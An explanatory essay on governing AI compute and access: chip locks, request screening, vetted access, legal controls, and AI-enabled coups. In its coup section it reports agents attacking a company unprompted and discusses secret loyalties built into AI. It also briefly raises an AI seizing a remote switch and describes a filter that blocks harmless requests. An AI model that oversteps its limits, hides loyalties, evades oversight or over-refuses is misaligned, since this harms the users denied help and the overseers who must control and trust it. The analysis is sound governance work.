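Researchers have suggested locks for AI similar to permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes one scheme in which chips would start a large job only after several parties, such as regulators and independent auditors, had signed it cryptographically. The paper cites PALs as a precedent, but it describes them as systems that need several authorized people, a description that fits the two-person rule better than the lock itself. It also calls the scheme speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme cases.

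The most detailed design comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. Manufacturers would build thousands of small "security blocks" into each AI chip, and each block would control some simple operation that the chip can't do without. A block would work like this:

1. When the chip powers up, the block's usage allowance is zero. The block generates a random number.
2. The chip's owner sends that number to an authorizer.
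3. The authorizer uses a secret key to sign a license that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits, and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up part of the allowance. When none is left, the block stops working until a new license arrives.

Nobody can reuse an old license, because the next random number will be different. The chip stops when its permission runs out, so the design doesn't need an "off" signal, which might never reach a stolen chip in a shielded building. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of a chip like Nvidia's H100, and a thief would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip. No chip has yet been built with this design, so attackers have not been able to test it.

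Other proposals would put the lock elsewhere. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) suggests operating licenses for data-center chips, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes "offline licensing", in which a key would unlock a set amount of computation and then expire. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which chips encrypt a model's weights during training so that only authorized chips can run the model.

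| Proposal | What the lock would block | Who might hold the key |
|---|---|---|
| Security blocks | All work on a chip without a recent license | National regulators, or countries that have signed an agreement |
| Operating licenses | Work on a data-center chip whose license has lapsed | The manufacturer or a regulator |
| Offline licensing | Full use of a chip after a set amount of work | A license provider |
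| Model locking | Running a trained model on unauthorized chips | A regulator, a treaty organization or a group of safety evaluators |
| Multiparty signing | Large jobs that one of the parties hasn't signed | Regulators, auditors or an international body |

None of these locks could control AI use the way a PAL controls the use of a nuclear weapon. Arming a nuclear weapon is one recognizable act, and a lock can block it without detecting its purpose. A chip performs the same kinds of arithmetic whether a model is planning an attack or doing something harmless. Petrie suggests that later versions might license only approved models or workloads, but an approved model could still be used for either. A chip license would therefore be a general permission, renewed every few days, rather than authorization for a specific use.

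A lock that fails shut also has different consequences for AI chips than for nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon that stays locked by mistake weakens deterrence, but on an ordinary day nobody notices. If a fault or an attack stopped licenses from arriving, AI chips in hospitals and power companies would stop working at about the same time. Petrie proposes making licenses last for days, to give engineers time to restore contact, and keeping several backups of the secret keys, because losing them all would disable the chips permanently. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* also warns that an attacker, or even an AI system acting against its makers' wishes, could take over a remote switch.

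The nuclear lock also enforced an authority that already existed. Kennedy knew who should decide when he ordered PALs for weapons in Europe. For AI, who should have that authority must be settled first, and Petrie leaves that question out of scope. One discouraging precedent is the Baruch Plan, the 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy. Hatz cites research concluding that the Soviet Union rejected it because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. An American power to switch off chips in India would look much the same.

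Even if governments agreed, chip locks would spread slowly, because new chips take years to design and make, and longer to replace those already in use. Meanwhile, developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of performance. Chip locks therefore seem most useful for the narrower purpose of making large numbers of stolen or smuggled chips worthless, which doesn't require anyone to judge what a user is doing.

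### What it would take to check every request

A screening system might be able to tell a dangerous use from a harmless one even if a lock can't, but the volume of ordinary use makes screening difficult. As a hypothetical example, suppose an AI company receives 1 billion requests a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous. Suppose also that it has a very good automated screen, which catches 99 percent of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest.

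| | Requests a day | Flagged | Allowed through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
| Harmless | 999,999,000 | 999,999 | 998,999,001 |
| Total | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,989 | 998,999,011 |

The screen flags about 1 million requests, of which roughly 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. Harmless requests outnumber dangerous ones by a million to one, so even a tiny error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones.

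If a person spends one minute on each flag, an eight-hour shift covers 480 of them. The company would need about 2,085 people at work every day, with no breaks. A large developer could afford that, but the reviewers might do little good. Each would see a real case about once every two shifts, and Anthropic's testers, described above, grew less careful after only 50 harmless prompts. One minute may also be too short to tell a security researcher from a burglar. At ten minutes a flag, the company would need more than 20,000 people, and users would have to wait during the review.

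A better screen would help a great deal. If it wrongly flagged only 0.01 percent of harmless requests, about 210 reviewers could handle the flags, and 1 flag in 100 would be real. For half of the flags to be real, the screen could wrongly flag only about one in a million harmless requests. It would still miss ten dangerous requests each day, and people who knew how it worked would try to disguise theirs.

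Anthropic avoids the queue by screening requests automatically. If Fable 5's filter blocks a request, the company tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the filter to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. No reviewer has to check these false alarms, but the users affected get worse answers. This is a nuisance for someone tidying up old code, but it could be serious for a security team responding to an attack.

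Nuclear weapons don't present this problem because they have no legitimate everyday uses. Almost every attempt to arm one should be refused, and a mistaken refusal does very little harm. This is largely why each use of a nuclear weapon can be centrally controlled.

### Controls on the strongest capabilities

A company has fewer approvals to make if it checks people instead of requests. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners through Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program, and it later released Mythos 5 the same way. OpenAI took a similar approach when it began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers got the full cyber capabilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI plans to widen access through a program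 called Daybreak.

Suppose 100 vetted organizations each make 10,000 requests a day, for a total of 1 million. A screen with the same error rate as before would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them, which two or three people could review. The reviewers would know which organization sent each request and could call to ask about it. Vetted access is still a standing permission, but someone has granted it to a known party for a known purpose.

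An access list doesn't protect against a dishonest employee or a stolen account, and it leaves out many who need the help. A small hospital or a foreign bank may be as exposed to attack as a large American utility, but is much less likely to make the list. It also matters who draws up the list. Anthropic chose its first partners, but in June the government decided which of them got Mythos 5 back. ITPro has since carried a report that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, which would mean that even an official safety tester depends on a company's consent.

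The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a power that resembles the June order. The Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to meet its legal duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first hold talks with the developer and make the developer's promises binding. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026.

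This procedure would address much of Anthropic's complaint about the June order, since it has a basis in statute and a court can review the result. It would also take much longer than an evening. Like the June order, it applies to a whole model, so a withdrawal would end harmless uses along with harmful ones.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for much less. Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed it on September 29, 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor might discover that a company ignores its own rules, but none of the three measures gives an outsider authority to refuse a particular use.

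| Control | Who decides | What they can stop | Can anyone enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export order, June 2026 | Commerce Department | A model, for whole groups of people | Yes, by law |
| Vetted access | The developer, sometimes with the government | The strongest functions, for anyone not on the list | Yes, by the developer, while it hosts the model |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | A model's availability in the EU | Yes, with fines |
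| White House accord | The companies | Whatever they choose to stop | No |

All four depend on someone being able to withdraw the model, and nobody can do that once its weights are public. Hatz notes that this has no real nuclear parallel, because a country can't copy a bomb and email it to a million people. A recall could at most make the developer take the files off its website and perhaps make cloud companies stop hosting them.

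How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the best hosted ones. In September 2026 the strongest open-weight model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 46.3, by Xiaomi's own account, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of general ability. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. The gap in points doesn't convert directly into a lag in months. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind on average, but that estimate is now old, and the lag in a specialized skill such as hacking could be longer or shorter.

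The lag sets a rough time limit on most central control. If open-weight models are six months behind in some dangerous skill, restricting the hosted models keeps that skill from the public for about six months. Chip locks could in theory extend the limit, because even a downloaded model needs chips to run on, but they would not affect chips people already own.

### The case for restriction

Some central control is possible, but that doesn't make it wise. The case for it is strongest where a single misuse could kill a great many people. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make this case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The paper is best known for the idea that rival states will deter each other from racing for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, but it also calls for nonproliferation, in which governments would keep AI that could serve as a weapon away from terrorists and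 other rogue actors.

They argue that fear of retaliation may deter a government from attacking but may not deter a small group that wants mass death. If AI could guide such a group through making a pathogen or disabling a power grid, the only safe course, in their view, would be to keep that ability out of its hands. They would therefore secure advanced chips and model weights, much as governments guard the uranium and plutonium that bombs require, and build safeguards into the models.

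Suppose 1 person in 10 million would use AI to cause a massacre if it were easy. Among 1 billion users, there would be about 100 such people. Among 100,000 specialists, there would probably be none, even before background checks. If each of the 100 had a real chance of succeeding, restricting access would be worth a good deal of inconvenience.

The argument's weak point is the phrase "if it were easy", because someone who learns from a model how to make a pathogen still has to obtain materials and do skilled work without being noticed. The argument also covers few capabilities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want countries to compete in AI and use it widely, so their argument gives little support for central control over everyday uses such as drafting letters or planning lessons.

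### The case for wide use and resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject nonproliferation as a general approach. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations take a long time to adopt new methods. They conclude that society has time to adapt and should aim for resilience, the capacity to limit the damage when something goes wrong and recover from it.

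They object to controlling the model partly because of the limited information available to it. A salesman and a swindler can send identical requests for a persuasive email. The bank that receives a suspicious transfer, or the mail system that handles the same message going to 10,000 people, has more information than the model had. Defenses therefore often work better where the attack arrives. The reviewers in the screening example might fail for the same reason, however many the company hired.

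They also think that restriction makes society more fragile. It depends on every holder of a dangerous model keeping it secure, so one leak can defeat it. It also leaves a few companies supplying everyone, so a flaw in one model, or its loss, affects all its customers at once. The June suspension was a mild example. Anyone who had built a business on Fable 5 alone struggled for three weeks, while a firm that could switch suppliers was barely affected.

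Resilience also has limits. A company with backups can recover from many cyberattacks, but there is no comparable recovery from an engineered pandemic. Defenders can also be slower than attackers. A software company may publish a fix the day after someone finds a flaw, but a hospital may not install it until a year later. Narayanan and Kapoor correctly reply that AI helps defenders find flaws too, and Project Glasswing exists for that purpose. But AI has so far helped more with finding flaws than with getting fixes installed everywhere.

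Later events give some reason to doubt their view. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. This claim comes from a developer praising its own product, but if it is even roughly right, some capabilities are developing faster than the institutions that have to cope with them.

If open-weight models will match a dangerous skill within months, a permanent ban is unrealistic. A short restriction may be the best use of those months, because giving defenders the skill first lets them repair the most important systems before attackers catch up. Glasswing works roughly like this. The plan only makes sense if defenders use the head start, and it suits cybersecurity much better than biology, where there may be no patch to install.

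Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's position would be stronger if controlled trials showed that people without training could complete dangerous laboratory work with a model's help but not without it, and weaker if such trials kept finding little difference. In cybersecurity, there will soon be a natural test, when open-weight models reach the level that Mythos 5 had in June 2026. If restriction had been holding back serious attacks by unskilled people, those attacks should then rise sharply. If they don't, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been closer to the truth, provided that investigators can tell which attacks used AI.

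### Could control over AI help someone seize power?

Narayanan and Kapoor worry that restriction will concentrate power in a few companies. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe something much worse, in which a head of state, a general or the chief of an AI company uses exclusive control over advanced AI to take over a country. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

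1. Anyone who seizes power, or keeps it illegally, has needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers, police and officials.
2. Those people can refuse, which limits what a leader can do.
3. Advanced AI could do much of their work.
4. Whoever controls the AI can make it obey where people would have refused.
5. If a few people alone control the most capable AI, they could therefore seize power with little help from anyone else.

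They see three ways this could happen. Leaders could openly replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone at an AI developer could build in a secret loyalty, so that systems which appear to serve the government actually serve that person. Or a small group could have exclusive access to capabilities such as superhuman planning or weapons design.

History supports the first two premises fairly well. In August 1991, by most accounts, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. Officers might also refuse an illegal nuclear order, though this is a weaker example of the same check. But human refusal has never been a dependable safeguard, since many coups have succeeded because enough soldiers obeyed orders.

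The third premise describes a possible future. AI already writes code and analyzes intelligence, and it could take over much of the work of monitoring opponents or producing propaganda. But it can't yet hold a checkpoint or arrest a judge, so a usurper would still need thousands of armed people, though perhaps fewer officials. How soon that changes depends on robots and autonomous weapons as much as on language models, and on whether governments give those systems real authority.

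The fourth premise holds only if AI does what its controllers want. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked a company although nobody had told them to, and a general planning a coup would be foolish to rely on such agents. But developers have good reasons to make their systems obedient and are working hard to do so. If they succeed, a general could rely on AI for a coup, unless the developers also train it to refuse clearly illegal orders.

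No one currently has the exclusive control that the last premise assumes, because several companies have models of roughly similar ability and open-weight models are not far behind. This is the best immediate reply to the argument, but it could weaken if one developer used AI to speed up its own research and pulled well ahead. The argument may also hold without exclusive control of AI throughout the economy. If a president controlled the armed forces' AI systems, and those systems had replaced soldiers, access to chatbots would give the public little protection.

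Critics can also point out that dispersal would let plotters in a small country rent the same models as everyone else and use them to plan a coup or find officials to blackmail. The government and the opposition would have the models too, so they could counter the plotters' planning and publicity, but they would be less able to counter hacking and weapons. Giving everyone the most dangerous tools would therefore be a poor defense against dictatorship.

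Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar instead propose AI systems that refuse to help with illegal seizures of power, audits that look for secret loyalties, and access to the most capable systems for several independent bodies. Access for several bodies is compatible with restricting public access. If only 100 organizations, including courts, legislatures and rival companies, could use a dangerous capability, most of the public would not have it, but no single person would control it. It would be more worrying if one official could grant or withdraw access at will.

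The June order moved partly in the second direction, since Mythos 5 came back first to organizations the government had approved. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that officials picked them for loyalty. But in August a federal judge found that the same administration had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it, though an appeals court upheld a related measure against the company. In a dispute like that one, officials would be tempted to use a power to switch models on and off for chosen customers as a weapon.

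*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out that sharing control through votes and vetoes makes it harder for one party to act alone, but also gives each party with a veto enormous power to block useful work. Those parties would need to know enough about a job to judge it, and some of that information might be private or a trade secret. Vetoes seem worthwhile for a few grave decisions, such as giving AI systems command over armed force, but far too clumsy for the daily work of an insurance office.

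The argument about coups would be stronger if AI took over more human jobs in the armed forces and police, if nobody outside the executive branch could inspect the systems doing those jobs, or if the leading developer pulled further ahead of the rest. It would be somewhat weaker if auditors showed that they could find secret loyalties that a test team had deliberately hidden, and if military models reliably refused plainly illegal orders, even from the top.
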